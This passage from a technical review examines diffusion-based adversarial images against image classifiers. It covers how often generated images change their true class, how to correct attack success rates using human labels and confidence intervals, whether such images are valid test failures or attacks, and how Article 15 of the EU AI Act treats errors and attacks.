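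If each viewer either notices the alteration or guesses, and $w$ is the share of wrong answers, then viewers noticed the alteration in a share $1 - 2w$ of cases. That is about 38% at the weakest setting and 49% at the strongest. For NCF, the attack that changes only a photograph's colours, 2.6% of answers were wrong, so by the same estimate viewers noticed in about 95% of cases.

These figures don't measure drift. NCF was the easiest attack to detect, but the colour changes it makes rarely turn a burger into something else. A dog whose markings have changed from one breed's to another's might be much harder to detect and still belong to a different class.

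The table lists what the main studies asked and found.

| Images | Question | Judges and agreement rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, house numbers and faces from a GAN | Which class does the image show? | Crowd workers, majority of five | Most images showed the requested class |
| 1,800 altered MNIST digits | Which digit is it? | Five people, no majority rule stated | 92.6% success in naming the original digit |
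| 1,000 altered ImageNet photographs | Which of two images did a computer modify? | Human annotators, one choice per pair | Wrong choice in 25% to 31% of cases |
| 60 NatADiff images | Does it contain the true class, the adversarial class or neither? | 22 people, no majority rule stated | True class 91%, adversarial class 7%, neither 2% |
| SD-NAE images from 200 searches | Does it still show the requested class? | The researchers themselves | 87 searches succeeded, no separate count of drift |

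### Digits: comparing attacks at similar drift

The GAN images in the first row come from Song and colleagues. An image that fooled the classifier counted only if the workers still saw the requested class.

Zhang and colleagues started with 20 originals of each digit and made one image from each original for each of the nine wrong digits, which gave 1,800 images per attack. They generated their own images with an energy-based model rather than a diffusion model. They tuned the settings of every attack until roughly 90% of the images kept their digit, so the 92.6% doesn't measure how often the attack would change the digit without that tuning.

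This adjustment makes the comparison between attacks much fairer, because an attack can usually raise its success rate by changing the images more, and here all four attacks had about the same allowance for doing so. ProbCW is a version of Zhang and colleagues' method that penalises ordinary pixel distance, and stAdv bends the image instead of changing its pixel values directly. MadryNet, an adversarially trained classifier, supplied the gradients.

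| Attack | People name the original digit | MadryNet fooled | Ordinary ResNet fooled | Adversarially trained ResNet fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 88.4% | 25.3% | 10.2% | 7.2% |
| ProbCW | 89.3% | 30.2% | 10.9% | 8.8% |
| stAdv | 90.1% | 29.4% | 12.5% | 11.5% |
| Energy-based model | 92.6% | 100% | 24.3% | 18.5% |

The 100% in the last row is partly due to selection, since the researchers discarded images that did not fool MadryNet. The transfer results in the two right-hand columns are more informative, and show that drift can badly distort a low success rate. For PGD, people failed to name the original digit in 11.6% of cases, while only 7.2% of the images fooled the adversarially trained ResNet. All of that classifier's "errors" could therefore be on images that people also did not read as the original digit.

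The guaranteed share of true successes, which is the success rate minus the share whose true class changed, is therefore zero for PGD on this classifier. For the energy-based model it is 18.5% minus 7.4%, or about 11%. Some of the human answers may be misreadings, since people occasionally misread untouched digits too, in which case the true shares would be higher.

The true class also changes more easily for some digits than for others. In a separate comparison, Zhang and colleagues set each attack just strong enough to fool the classifier in most cases. At that strength, PGD visibly changed the images' meaning. With ProbCW and stAdv, zeros lost their roundness and most of the altered 1s took on the shape of the target digit. Averaging over all ten digits hides these differences, and could hide much more with ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

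### The user study of NatADiff

Collins and colleagues ran their study to check their chosen mixing weight of 0.2. They showed 22 people 60 randomly selected images made with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, some with random target classes and some with similar ones. Because many ImageNet classes are unfamiliar to untrained people, the study used only 148 that the researchers considered easy to recognise. Their label-flip rate of 9% is the sum of the 7% of answers that named the adversarial class and the 2% that named neither that class nor the true one.

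This is a share of answers, and the share of images that changed class could be quite different. If all 22 people judged the same 60 images, they gave 1,320 answers, of which about 119 did not name the intended class. If those answers were spread evenly, about two people dissented on each image, and every image would keep its intended class under a majority vote. If they were concentrated, they could overturn up to nine images, or 15%, since it takes at least 12 dissenters to outvote the rest. Publishing the answers for each image would show which case is closer to the truth.

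The study's 9% rate is also less precise than it would be with 1,320 independent answers. People who look at the same ambiguous picture tend to hesitate over the same thing, so most of the uncertainty comes from having only 60 pictures. Treating the answers as independent would give a 95% confidence interval of about 8% to 11%, while using 60 as the sample size gives roughly 4% to 19%.

Collins and colleagues had themselves inspected images at the same mixing weight and seen none that had flipped or contained both classes. The two results are less contradictory than they seem, because finding no flipped images among 50 would rule out only a true rate above about 6%. The researchers also knew which object to expect, so they may have accepted images that someone without that knowledge would not.

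The study pooled random and similar targets, although the two should drift in different ways. People would notice the large change needed to turn a burger into a banana, but most would miss the small change needed to turn one kind of terrier into another. The pooled results could therefore make drift look rarer than it is for similar targets.

Collins and colleagues note that an attacker could look through the images and discard those whose true class has changed. This would make drift a minor problem for an attacker who needs only a handful of images. Such filtering doesn't make the published success rate easier to interpret, because that rate still includes the images an attacker would discard.

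### Methods without independent judges

For SD-NAE, Lin and colleagues judged the pictures themselves. They chose ten unambiguous classes, which should make mistakes rare, but they knew what each picture was supposed to show and had an interest in the result. The pictures were also only 128 by 128 pixels before enlargement, which makes fine details hard to check.

Of 200 searches, 87 succeeded and 113 failed. In some of the failures the classifier presumably stayed correct throughout, and in others it may have changed its answer only after the picture no longer showed the right object. The reported results don't include a count of failures of the second kind, so the share of searches lost to drift could be anything from zero to 56.5%.

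Lin and colleagues call their 43.5% a lower bound because it excludes pictures that changed class but were still misclassified. Such pictures are poor test cases, however, because a tester who asked for broccoli and labelled the result broccoli would record the wrong expected answer.

Chen, Cheng and colleagues, whose method queries the victim classifier, report no human check. They conclude from automated image metrics that their attacks preserve the content of the photographs, and they describe a few examples in which the main objects look intact. This is reasonable indirect evidence for an attack that changes a photograph only slightly, but it is weaker for the variant that steers towards a competing class.

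Their table of metrics also shows, incidentally, that such scores are a poor guide to class. They ran NatADiff too and compared each of its pictures with a photograph of the same class. The average SSIM was 0.18, compared with 0.66 for DiffAttack. NatADiff never used the photographs, so its low score does not mean that it destroyed their content. In Collins and colleagues' study, people still recognised the intended class in NatADiff's pictures 91% of the time.

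### What software testers have measured

Researchers in software testing have a more direct interest in the question, because an invalid test image wastes an engineer's time. They usually separate validity from label preservation. An image is valid if people can recognise it as belonging to the classifier's input domain, and it preserves its label if it still shows the expected class. A clear picture of an 8 that should have been a 3 is valid but does not preserve its label.

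Riccio and Tonella (2023), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, studied five test generators on three classification tasks with 220 human assessors. Automated validators accepted 84% of the generated images, but the images did not always keep their expected label. The validators agreed with people 78% of the time and did worse on datasets whose images contain many features.

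*Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) compared variational autoencoders (an older, simpler type of generator), GANs and diffusion models on five tasks. It used 364 human evaluations to judge whether the generated images were valid and kept their intended label. The simple generators were good enough for MNIST. On complex images such as those in ImageNet, diffusion models produced more images that were both valid and misclassified.

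The second study gives some reason to expect diffusion attacks to drift less than GAN attacks on photographs, as Dai and colleagues predicted. The rates themselves do not apply to AdvDiff or NatADiff, because even attacks that use the same diffusion model can drift at different rates, depending on how hard they push, as in the two-class example, and when they stop.

The testers' procedure applies to other studies much better than their numbers do. For instance, asking separately whether each picture was recognisable and which class it showed would have revealed whether the 2% of "neither" answers for NatADiff came from unrecognisable pictures or from clear pictures of a third object.

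### Correcting a success rate

Once people have labelled the pictures, correcting the success rate is simple. Of $N$ generated images, let $M$ be the number that the classifier gets "wrong" when judged by the intended label. Among those $M$, let $C$ be the number that have changed class and $U$ the number that nobody can recognise. The share of valid failures is

$$A_{\text{valid}} = \frac{M - C - U}{N}$$

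Suppose an attack produces 1,000 images and the classifier mislabels 990, for a reported success rate of 99%. Human judges find that the true class has changed in 150 of the 990 and that another 100 are unrecognisable. These groups do not overlap, because an unrecognisable image has no true class. That leaves 740 valid failures, so the corrected rate is 74%. This assumes that the 740 images are also inputs the classifier is meant to handle, which labelling alone does not establish.

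Few groups can afford to have people label 990 images, so they would label a random sample. If 15 of 100 sampled images have changed class, the estimate is 15%, but another sample would give a somewhat different number. The Wilson interval shows by how much. For an observed share $\hat p$ among $n$ images, its limits are

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

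with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. Unlike the simplest textbook formula, it never goes below zero, which matters when drift is rare. For 15 out of 100 it runs from 9% to 23%.

This uncertainty carries over to the corrected success rate. If the same sample also contains ten unrecognisable images, 25 of the 100 are invalid, with an interval of about 17% to 34%. The corrected success rate is therefore between 65% and 82%. Two attacks with reported rates of 99% and 95% could easily swap ranks after this correction. Labelling four times as many images roughly halves the interval's width. With 60 changed images out of 400, the interval for drift narrows to between 12% and 19%.

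NatADiff's success rates on ResNet-50 were 96.9% with random targets and 99.3% with similar ones. Reducing these by 9% leaves about 88% and 90%, and using the wider range of 4% to 19% gives rates from 79% to 95%. Either way, most of the successes on the surrogate appear to be real errors, at least for the classes in the study.

NatADiff's random-target images fooled the eight other classifiers 52% of the time on average. Nearly all the images whose true class has drifted will be among these apparent successes, because good classifiers will give them their new class, which counts as an error. If 9% of all the images drifted, they would account for 9 of the 52 percentage points. That would leave a transfer rate of 43% and make about one success in six false. Reducing the 52% by 9% of itself, to 47%, would be too small a correction. To measure this properly, one has to draw the sample from each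 classifier's own errors, or label a common sample and check each classifier's predictions on it.

Showing how many of the remaining failures the attack *caused* still requires an unguided control, and people should label its pictures as well.

**Allowing for mistakes by the judges.** People will reject some perfectly good pictures and accept some bad ones. Let $e$ be the share of good pictures they reject and $s$ the share of changed pictures they reject. If the true drift is $d$, the share they reject overall is

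$$r = d\,s + (1-d)\,e, \qquad \text{so} \qquad d = \frac{r - e}{s - e}$$

Researchers can measure both $e$ and $s$ by mixing ordinary photographs into the test, some with their correct label as the "intended" one and some with a wrong label. If judges reject 15% of the attacked pictures, 4% of the correctly labelled photographs and 90% of the wrongly labelled ones, the estimate of drift falls from 15% to about 13%.

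By the same formula, an automated judge with 78% accuracy is of little use for counting rare drift. Suppose it correctly judges 78% of the unchanged pictures and 78% of the changed ones, and that 10% have changed. It would reject about 28% of all the pictures, and more than two-thirds of those would be unchanged. A vision-language model might do better and could label thousands of images cheaply, but someone would first have to measure its own $e$ and $s$ against human labels, on attacked pictures as well as ordinary photographs.

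### How the classes and the questions affect the answers

**Fine-grained classes.** An untrained judge who cannot tell two dog breeds apart cannot say whether one has turned into the other. Collins and colleagues tried to avoid this by choosing easy classes, but their list includes 15 dog breeds. One is the kuvasz, a large white dog that many people would confuse with another ImageNet class, the Great Pyrenees. The list also contains both of ImageNet's "crane" classes, and people could not tell which one was meant if the questionnaire used only the short name.

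A study can deal with classes that ordinary viewers cannot tell apart in two sensible ways. It can employ people who know the breeds, or train judges with reference photographs and test them before they start. Alternatively, it can merge the classes, for example by asking whether the picture shows a dog and counting the classifier as wrong only if it names something other than a dog. Merging loses information about subtle errors, but it avoids counting mistakes that the judges could not have recognised. Leaving out the hard classes, as Collins and colleagues meant to do, gives a clearer result that applies only to the easy ones.

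The NatADiff questionnaire had no option for pictures containing both classes, so some of the 91% may be such pictures. The classifier was arguably right about those.

It would be better to let people tick every object they see and then ask which is the main one. Suppose 91 of 100 misclassified pictures keep their intended object, but 20 of those 91 also contain the object the classifier named. Only 71 are then clear errors. The other 20 belong in a separate category, because whether they count as errors depends on whether the classifier's task is to name the main object or any object present.

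Asking people whether a picture shows the intended class, such as a burger, tends to hide drift, because they look for a burger and may find one in a shape they would otherwise have called a cake. Naming the target class can have the opposite effect, because people may then notice a faint banana they would have overlooked. The NatADiff study named both classes, so the net effect is hard to guess.

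Judges labelling digits can choose from all ten, but a full list of 1,000 classes is impractical. Instead, judges can first describe the picture in their own words, then choose from a short shuffled list containing the intended class, the target class, the classifiers' predictions, a few unrelated classes, "something else" and "cannot tell". They should not know which of these the attacker requested. The descriptions need some interpretation, since someone who writes "sandwich" may or may not mean a burger, but they show what a person sees before being given any options.

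Under a majority rule, a picture keeps its class whether 12 of 22 people call it a burger or all 22 do. The first case is a much weaker test of the classifier, since almost half the judges also did not call the picture a burger. Requiring agreement from, say, 80% of the judges would remove such pictures from the valid failures without counting them as changes of class. The threshold affects the corrected rate, so researchers should fix it before they see the labels.

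### Is there an overall drift rate?

No overall rate can be given. Three published figures are close to 10%, but they do not independently confirm one another. For NatADiff, 9% of answers did not name the intended class. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, people did not name the original digit in 7.4% of cases. Collins and colleagues cite a 10% flip rate from Dai and colleagues for adversarial guidance on MNIST, and present their own result as comparable.

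The resemblance means very little. Zhang and colleagues had tuned their attack to keep the true class of about 90% of the digits, so their figure had to be near 10%, and it doesn't come from a diffusion model. A flip rate for handwritten digits is also a poor guide to photographs, because a few strokes can turn one digit into another, while turning a burger into a banana takes many changes. Only the NatADiff figure comes from people looking at photograph-like pictures from a gradient-guided diffusion attack, and it applies to one surrogate, one mixing weight and a selected set of classes.

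Changing any of these could greatly affect the rate. Plain guidance from an ordinary classifier probably changes the true class much less often than NatADiff does, while attacks on adversarially trained classifiers could well change it more often. AdvDiffuser's generated faces are an obvious set to check, and people could label a few hundred of them in an afternoon.

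## Valid test failures or attacks: the arguments and their evidence

When a classifier labels an obvious burger "banana", a software tester might report a bug. A security researcher might reply that somebody had to search for this picture and that ordinary users will never see one like it.

The same picture can be both an attack and a valid test failure. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, define an adversarial example as an input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake. This definition concerns the picture's origin. Showing that the picture is also a valid test failure takes separate evidence, because that depends on what it shows and what the classifier is for.

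### The case for test failures

The theoretical argument comes from Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*. They assume that natural images lie on a *manifold*, a surface with few dimensions inside the huge space of possible pixel arrays. Moving along the surface changes things like the slant of a letter. Moving off it produces patterns that no natural image contains. An *on-manifold adversarial example* for an image with label $y$ is an altered version $\tilde x$ for which

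$$f(\tilde x) \neq y \quad\text{but}\quad p(y \mid \tilde x) > p(y' \mid \tilde x)\ \ \text{for all}\ y' \neq y$$

Here $p$ is the true distribution of images and labels, so the second condition rules out class drift. Stutz and colleagues argue that misclassifying such an image is simply a generalisation error, because the image could have appeared in the test set and the classifier would have got it wrong there.

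The test used FONTS, an artificial dataset of the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. Because the process that generated the images was known, the manifold was known exactly. When PGD attacked the pixels, the nearest point on the manifold was almost always the original image, so the attack had moved almost straight off the manifold. Searching over the transformations instead produced misclassified letters that were, for example, tilted differently.

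They then trained classifiers on between 250 and 40,000 images. More training data reduced both the test error and the success rate of the on-manifold attack, but it hardly changed the success rate of the pixel attack on normally trained classifiers. Both results would be expected if the on-manifold attack finds ordinary test errors and the pixel attack finds something else.

The evidence is weaker for more realistic images. For small pictures of clothes, Stutz and colleagues had to learn the manifold with a generator, and the link with test error was less clear. They attributed this to the generated images not being close enough to real errors. On faces of 56 by 48 pixels, most on-manifold examples were not very realistic.

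Modern diffusion models produce far better pictures, which helps the argument. But Stutz and colleagues limited how far the search could move in the generator's input and trained a separate generator for each class. Most diffusion attacks have no comparable limit and rely on a label or prompt to keep the class. One could repeat the experiment with a diffusion attack by training the same classifier on growing amounts of data and attacking every version at the same guidance scale. Published white-box success rates can't replace this experiment because most are too close to 100% to show whether better classifiers are harder to attack.

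Collins and colleagues make a more concrete case for NatADiff. A natural error contains no perturbation, so a defence that removes perturbations has nothing to remove. The same is true of a generated picture that a classifier mislabels because of something visible in it. Real photographs with the same feature should then cause the same mistake, and an engineer could collect them to fix the fault. This argument depends on visible content being the cause. The similarity to ImageNet-A that Collins and colleagues cite is weak evidence for this, because other attacks achieve it without adding misleading context.

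A failure is still valid if someone had to search for it. Software testers look for inputs that break a program, and a crash is a bug however long it took to find. Brown and colleagues go further and want classifiers that never make a confident mistake on an unambiguous picture. Their example is a self-driving car whose vision system confidently reports that nobody is in front of the car when somebody is, and a single mistake of that kind matters even if it is very rare.

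### The case for attacks

A search that continues until the classifier fails will usually succeed, even if the classifier hardly ever fails otherwise. NatADiff makes up to five attempts per image and strengthens the attack each time. Gilmer and colleagues cite an experiment on an artificial dataset in which an adversary could reliably find errors in a model with a test error rate below $10^{-8}$. An attack success rate of 99% is therefore compatible with almost any failure rate in ordinary use.

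The picture may also contain a pattern that no camera would produce, because plain guidance from an ordinary classifier tends to add one. Under Stutz and colleagues' account, such a pattern would take the picture off the manifold, so the error would not be a generalisation error.

This is a strong objection to AdvDiff's attacks on ordinary classifiers, because those attacks produce pictures that barely differ from unguided ones. It applies less to NatADiff, SD-NAE and SemDiff, which change visible content. But these methods also follow a classifier's gradients, so they may add a hidden pattern as well as the visible changes.

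A further objection is that guided images don't measure how often a classifier fails. Gilmer and colleagues call test error the best unbiased estimate of the error rate on the distribution the test set came from. Ian Goodfellow, a coauthor, disagreed with part of this discussion and gave his own view in a subsection. He argues that a standard test set may not resemble the conditions in which people use the model, and that for security it also matters whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models. His example is a one-step gradient attack. The images it can produce make up zero volume of the space of all images, yet most undefended models are very likely to misclassify at least one of them.

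Goodfellow's point limits the objection about frequency. Guided images don't provide the failure rate needed to judge how reliable a classifier is in normal use. But a defender needs to know how easily an attacker can find errors, and the attack success rate is relevant to that, provided the images still show their intended class.

### Which attackers would use these pictures?

The claim that the pictures are attacks also requires evidence, because an attack matters in practice only if somebody would carry it out. Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by what they must achieve and look for a real situation that fits each kind. The last column of the table adds the diffusion methods that would suit each attacker.

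| What the attacker needs | Gilmer and colleagues' example | Suitable diffusion methods |
|---|---|---|
| A change that nobody can detect | They found no convincing example | None that guarantees it |
| A given picture with its content intact | Posting compromising images of a particular person despite a filter | DiffAttack and its successors |
| Any picture with the required content | Spam, or objectionable images on social media | AdvDiff, NatADiff, SD-NAE |
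| An input that arouses no suspicion | A disguised face that must pass both cameras and guards | Few, because the attacker needs a physical disguise |
| Any input that works | Unlocking a stolen phone with face recognition | All, but the picture need not look natural |

Natural-looking pictures help an attacker only if a person will look at them and might object. Gilmer and colleagues note that people who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing matches already evade automatic detection by cropping the video or filming a screen, and their viewers don't mind. Users of an app that recognises hot dogs fooled it with real objects, including a dachshund in a hot-dog costume, apparently without machine-learning expertise. Gilmer and colleagues also tested drawing a line at a random angle across handwritten digits, and needed a median of six queries to mislead a classifier that was then the best defended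 against norm-bounded attacks.

The common example of altered stop signs is also unconvincing. An attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which works in any light and requires no knowledge of the car's software.

An attacker who can upload digital files is therefore the most plausible user of diffusion attacks, particularly if people review what the automatic filter lets through. This attacker gains nothing if the picture passes the filter because the steering removed the prohibited content. Such class drift makes an image useless for this attack as well as invalid as a test failure.

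### Four tests of validity

The definition of a valid test failure requires an image to be recognisable, keep its class and fall within the intended inputs. For guided images, the error must also be reproducible without the optimised perturbation, because a hidden pattern could be causing it.

Brown and colleagues wrote strict rules for the first two tests. In their proposed contest, at least three judges examine each picture an attacker submits. The picture counts only if every judge says it definitely contains either a bird or a bicycle and definitely does not contain the other. The object has to fill at least half of the picture, with no part hidden or outside the frame. It has to be a real bird or bicycle, not a toy or a painting, although a photorealistic rendering is allowed. A defender who considers a picture ambiguous can appeal to a review board.

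The classifier may decline to answer on any picture from an attacker, but on no more than a fifth of a set of ordinary photographs. An attacker wins only if the classifier gives the wrong answer with confidence.

A picture of a burger with a banana beside it would not count under similar rules for burgers and bananas, because it clearly contains both. Many pictures of similar dog breeds would also be excluded, because three judges would rarely all be certain of the breed. Success rates for diffusion attacks normally include such pictures, as well as the classifier's low-confidence errors. The five evaluation criteria in *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* include success rate, transfer and the number of queries, but not whether the image keeps its true class.

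The contest rules are appropriate for supporting a claim that a classifier made an indefensible mistake, but they are too strict for choosing test cases in general. They would exclude an image of a pedestrian half hidden behind a van, whom a car still has to recognise.

Whether a picture belongs to the intended inputs depends on the application. A program that sorts holiday photographs should cope with a burger on a beach, but a camera above a conveyor belt in a burger factory will never photograph one. So a picture can look natural and still fail this test. Some strange-looking pictures pass it, because, as Gilmer and colleagues point out, self-driving cars have to deal with blown-over signs and with pedestrians whose shirts have road signs printed on them. ImageNet has no stated intended use, so researchers have to specify one before they can apply this test to ImageNet classifiers.

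One can test whether an error is reproducible by first shifting, compressing or purifying the picture. If the classifier then labels it correctly, a fragile pattern probably caused the error. If the error remains, one can identify the visible feature that seems responsible and collect new pictures with and without it, using no guidance. Suppose a classifier mislabels 40 of 100 photographs of burgers in curved yellow buns, but only 5 of 100 in round brown ones. The photographs are then enough to establish that the bun is a real cause of failure, without the original generated picture.

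The table's entries are rough judgements of how each family of methods would do, based on the available experiments. They are not measured pass rates.

| Method | Recognisable | Keeps its class | Within the intended inputs | Reproducible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDiff against an ordinary classifier | Usually, at moderate guidance scales | Usually, if the generator drew the right class | Yes, if generated pictures are acceptable | Mostly not |
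| DiffAttack, TRAIL and ObjectAdv | Usually | Less certain between similar classes | Often, because a suitable photograph can be the source | Partly |
| NatADiff | Usually | Usually, but some pictures may contain both classes | Depends on whether mixed scenes are expected | Often, though a hidden pattern also contributes |
| SD-NAE and SemDiff | Often, with some absurd results | Plausible, but lacks a good independent check | Depends on the attribute or scene | Good prospects, especially for named attributes |
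| AdvDiffuser against an adversarially trained classifier | Usually | Doubtful when no photograph protects the object | Depends on the picture | Likely, but possibly because the class changed |

No family is likely to pass all four tests every time, because larger visible changes raise both the chance of finding a reproducible cause and the risk of drift.

The fourth test is most direct with SemDiff, because SemDiff changes named attributes and a tester can look for real faces that have them.

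Losses on each test add up. Suppose 95% of an attack's successes are recognisable, 90% of those keep their class, 80% of the remainder are suitable inputs and half of what is left is reproducible. Only 34% of the successes are then valid test failures, so a high success rate alone is a poor measure of how many useful test cases an attack has produced.

### Why guided images give no failure rate

Even if every picture passed all four tests, the share that fools the classifier would not be the classifier's failure rate in ordinary use, because guidance makes misleading pictures much more common than they are naturally. In principle, weighting each picture can correct for this.

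Let $p(x)$ be the probability density of image $x$ among natural inputs and $q(x)$ its density among guided samples. Let $F(x)$ be 1 if the classifier's answer differs from the true class and 0 otherwise. The natural failure rate is

$$R = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}[F(x)] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,F(x)\right] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,F(x_i)$$

where $x_1, \ldots, x_n$ are the guided samples. The method, known as importance sampling, works only if the guided sampler can produce every kind of natural image on which the classifier fails.

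Suppose 1% of natural burger photographs show a yellow plate. The classifier gets half of these photographs wrong and all the others right, so its failure rate is 0.5%. If guidance puts a yellow plate in 80% of pictures, 40% of the guided pictures fool the classifier. Each picture with a yellow plate should have a weight of 0.01/0.8 = 0.0125. Multiplying 40% by 0.0125 gives the correct rate of 0.5%.

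With real images, nobody can write down the density $p$ of all the photographs that a classifier will be given. The guidance formula doesn't provide the density $q$ either, because the sampler doesn't draw from the distribution that the formula seems to describe.

For a sampler that adds random noise, there is a partial solution. One can weight the whole sampling path instead of the finished picture. Suppose guidance shifts the mean of each step by $s\,\sigma_t^2\,g_t$, where the gradient $g_t$ depends only on the image before that step, and let $\varepsilon_t$ be the noise that the sampler drew. Dividing the unguided normal density by the guided one at every step and multiplying the results gives

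$$w = \exp\!\Big(-\sum_t \big(s\,\sigma_t\, g_t \cdot \varepsilon_t + \tfrac{1}{2}\, s^2 \sigma_t^2 \|g_t\|^2\big)\Big)$$

With these weights, the guided samples give an unbiased estimate of the failure rate on the *unguided* generator's pictures, but the estimate can be useless in practice. The expected value of the second part of the sum is the KL divergence between guided and unguided paths, which Lee and colleagues call energy in their work on DPAC. If this divergence is 20, a typical weight is about $e^{-20}$, or two in a billion, although the weights have to average 1. Almost all of that average then comes from samples too rare to appear in a set of 2,000 pictures.

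Deterministic DDIM sampling, which AdvDiff uses on ImageNet, adds no noise, so this formula doesn't apply. Instead, one would have to calculate how strongly the guided and unguided samplers each stretch or compress the space around the finished image. For Stable Diffusion's latents, that involves matrices with 16,384 rows and columns. NatADiff makes $q$ even harder to calculate, because the classifier's output determines whether the sampler runs again with stronger guidance.

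Attacks on photographs cover only some of the natural images on which the classifier might fail. DiffAttack, for example, turns each source photograph into one altered picture, and weighting the results can't make up for images that the method never produces.

A tester can usually avoid these calculations. If the classifier fails on at least a few per cent of the generator's pictures, the tester can measure that rate directly with an unguided control. For rarer failures, the tester can use guided images to find a possible cause and ordinary photographs to measure how much it matters. In the burger example, yellow plates appear in 1% of a random sample of real photographs, and the classifier fails on 50% of a separate collection of photographs with yellow plates. Multiplying the two gives a failure rate of 0.5% from this cause, without calculating any density. Other causes may make the total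 higher.

### Do the images help to repair classifiers?

If guided images are ordinary test failures, training on them with the correct labels should reduce ordinary test errors. Stutz and colleagues found this for their on-manifold examples. On FONTS, where they knew the manifold, training on such examples clearly improved accuracy, especially with few training images. The benefit was smaller on handwritten characters and smaller still on pictures of clothes, where the generator matched the data less well. Training on deliberately chosen rotations, shifts and similar transformations restored the benefit.

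They point out that this kind of training finds hard images regardless of how likely those images are to occur. Training can therefore benefit from guided images even though they can't be used to estimate a failure rate. However, the labels must be correct and the images realistic.

Chen and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers on images from AdvDiffuser and compared them with a classifier trained on norm-bounded examples. They trained one model on altered photographs, another on images generated from noise, and a third on both. The table gives each model's accuracy in per cent. The perceptual attack uses a neural network's features to keep the altered image similar to the original.

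| Test images | Trained on altered photographs | Trained on images from noise | Trained on both | Norm-bounded baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 81.8 | 61.2 | 67.0 | 90.2 |
| Norm-bounded, 8/255 per colour value | 8.0 | 22.8 | 12.3 | 33.4 |
| Norm-bounded, Euclidean length 1 | 7.8 | 25.4 | 13.6 | 38.6 |
| JPEG-based attack | 3.0 | 17.6 | 8.6 | 6.4 |
| Colour changes (ReColorAdv) | 39.0 | 34.4 | 35.0 | 38.0 |
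| Perceptual attack (LPA) | 35.6 | 30.2 | 30.6 | 0.0 |
| Bending the image (stAdv) | 1.5 | 6.8 | 2.4 | 0.4 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that their training gives some robustness to attacks not used in training. The perceptual attack is the only one against which all three models do far better than the baseline. The baseline does about as well as the three models against colour changes, and it does better than the model trained on altered photographs against the JPEG-based attack.

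The baseline does much better against norm-bounded attacks, as expected, since it trained on them. AdvDiffuser's images seem to have given some protection too, though far less than training on the bounded attack itself, so the first model's 8.0% should not be read as damage done by those images. In another of Chen and colleagues' tests, a normally trained classifier had 0% accuracy when the Euclidean length of the change was limited to 0.5, while the model trained on AdvDiffuser's images kept 7.8% at a limit of 1.0.

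The most relevant evidence on whether these images are valid test failures is accuracy on unaltered images, and it counts against that view. The same architecture reached 94.7% with normal training. Training on altered photographs lowered this to 81.8%, and training on images generated from noise lowered it to 61.2%. If the generated images had been correctly labelled and similar to those in the test set, accuracy would probably have risen.

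Class drift could explain part of the loss. A generated image that has changed from a cat into a dog but is still labeled "cat" trains the classifier on a wrong label. The loss was larger for images generated from noise, which had no source photograph to help keep them in their class. But unrealistic or repetitive images could also cause the loss, as could the general difficulty of learning from attacked images. People could label a sample of the training images to measure the drift. Training another model on unguided images from the same generator would show how much of the loss comes from the generator alone.

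Under the attack limited to 8/255, the model trained on images generated from noise kept 22.8% accuracy, while the model trained on altered photographs kept 8.0%. AdvDiffuser's mask may explain the difference. It protects the main object in a photograph, so the altered photographs may have given the model little training on changes to the object itself.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often attackers appear and what they do. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison that weights a model's accuracy with and without an attack by how often the attack occurs. Applied to this table, with the perceptual attack as the only threat, the model trained on altered photographs is better than the baseline if more than 19% of inputs are attacks:

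$$\frac{90.2 - 81.8}{(90.2 - 81.8) + (35.6 - 0.0)} \approx 0.19$$

If attackers use either norm-bounded attack, the baseline is better at any frequency.

An attacker who can choose the best of all the attacks would defeat every model in the table, reducing accuracy to 0% for the baseline, 1.5% for the model trained on altered photographs, and 6.8% for the one trained on images from noise. Gilmer and colleagues also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unaltered images and hopes for a mistake. This works on about one image in ten against the baseline, but on nearly two in five against the model trained on images from noise.

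### How European law divides errors from attacks

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, which applies to high-risk AI systems, covers ordinary errors and deliberate attacks in separate paragraphs. Paragraph 4, in the text published by activeMind.legal, requires these systems to be as resilient as possible to "errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the system or its environment. Paragraph 5, on cybersecurity, requires measures, where appropriate, against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake" (quoted from Mishcon de Reya's *Article 15*), and lists adversarial examples as one kind.

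The European Commission's *Article 15* page separates the two duties in its summary, which is not legally binding. A compliance checklist in Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* also lists tests under difficult or imperfect conditions separately from cybersecurity tests.

As worded, paragraph 5 applies to an input based on how it was made, much like Gilmer and colleagues' definition. A guided image seems to fall under it however natural it looks, because somebody designed it to mislead the classifier. If ordinary photographs with the same visible feature also cause the error, the weakness seems to fall under paragraph 4 as well. A provider could then use the guided images as evidence of vulnerability to attack and the photographs as evidence of ordinary errors.

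Providers must also state their system's accuracy in the instructions for use. An attack success rate on guided images would be the wrong basis for that figure because it doesn't measure how often the system fails in normal use.

These duties do not apply yet because the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, the article applies from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by Annex I. Annex III includes some uses of biometrics, and Annex I covers products such as medical devices (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The original date for Annex III systems was 2 August 2026 (Mondaq, *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today*, 2026).

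Article 15 applies to an image classifier if its use makes it high-risk, and recognising images is not enough by itself to do that. Systems on the market before the relevant date generally fall under the new duties only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

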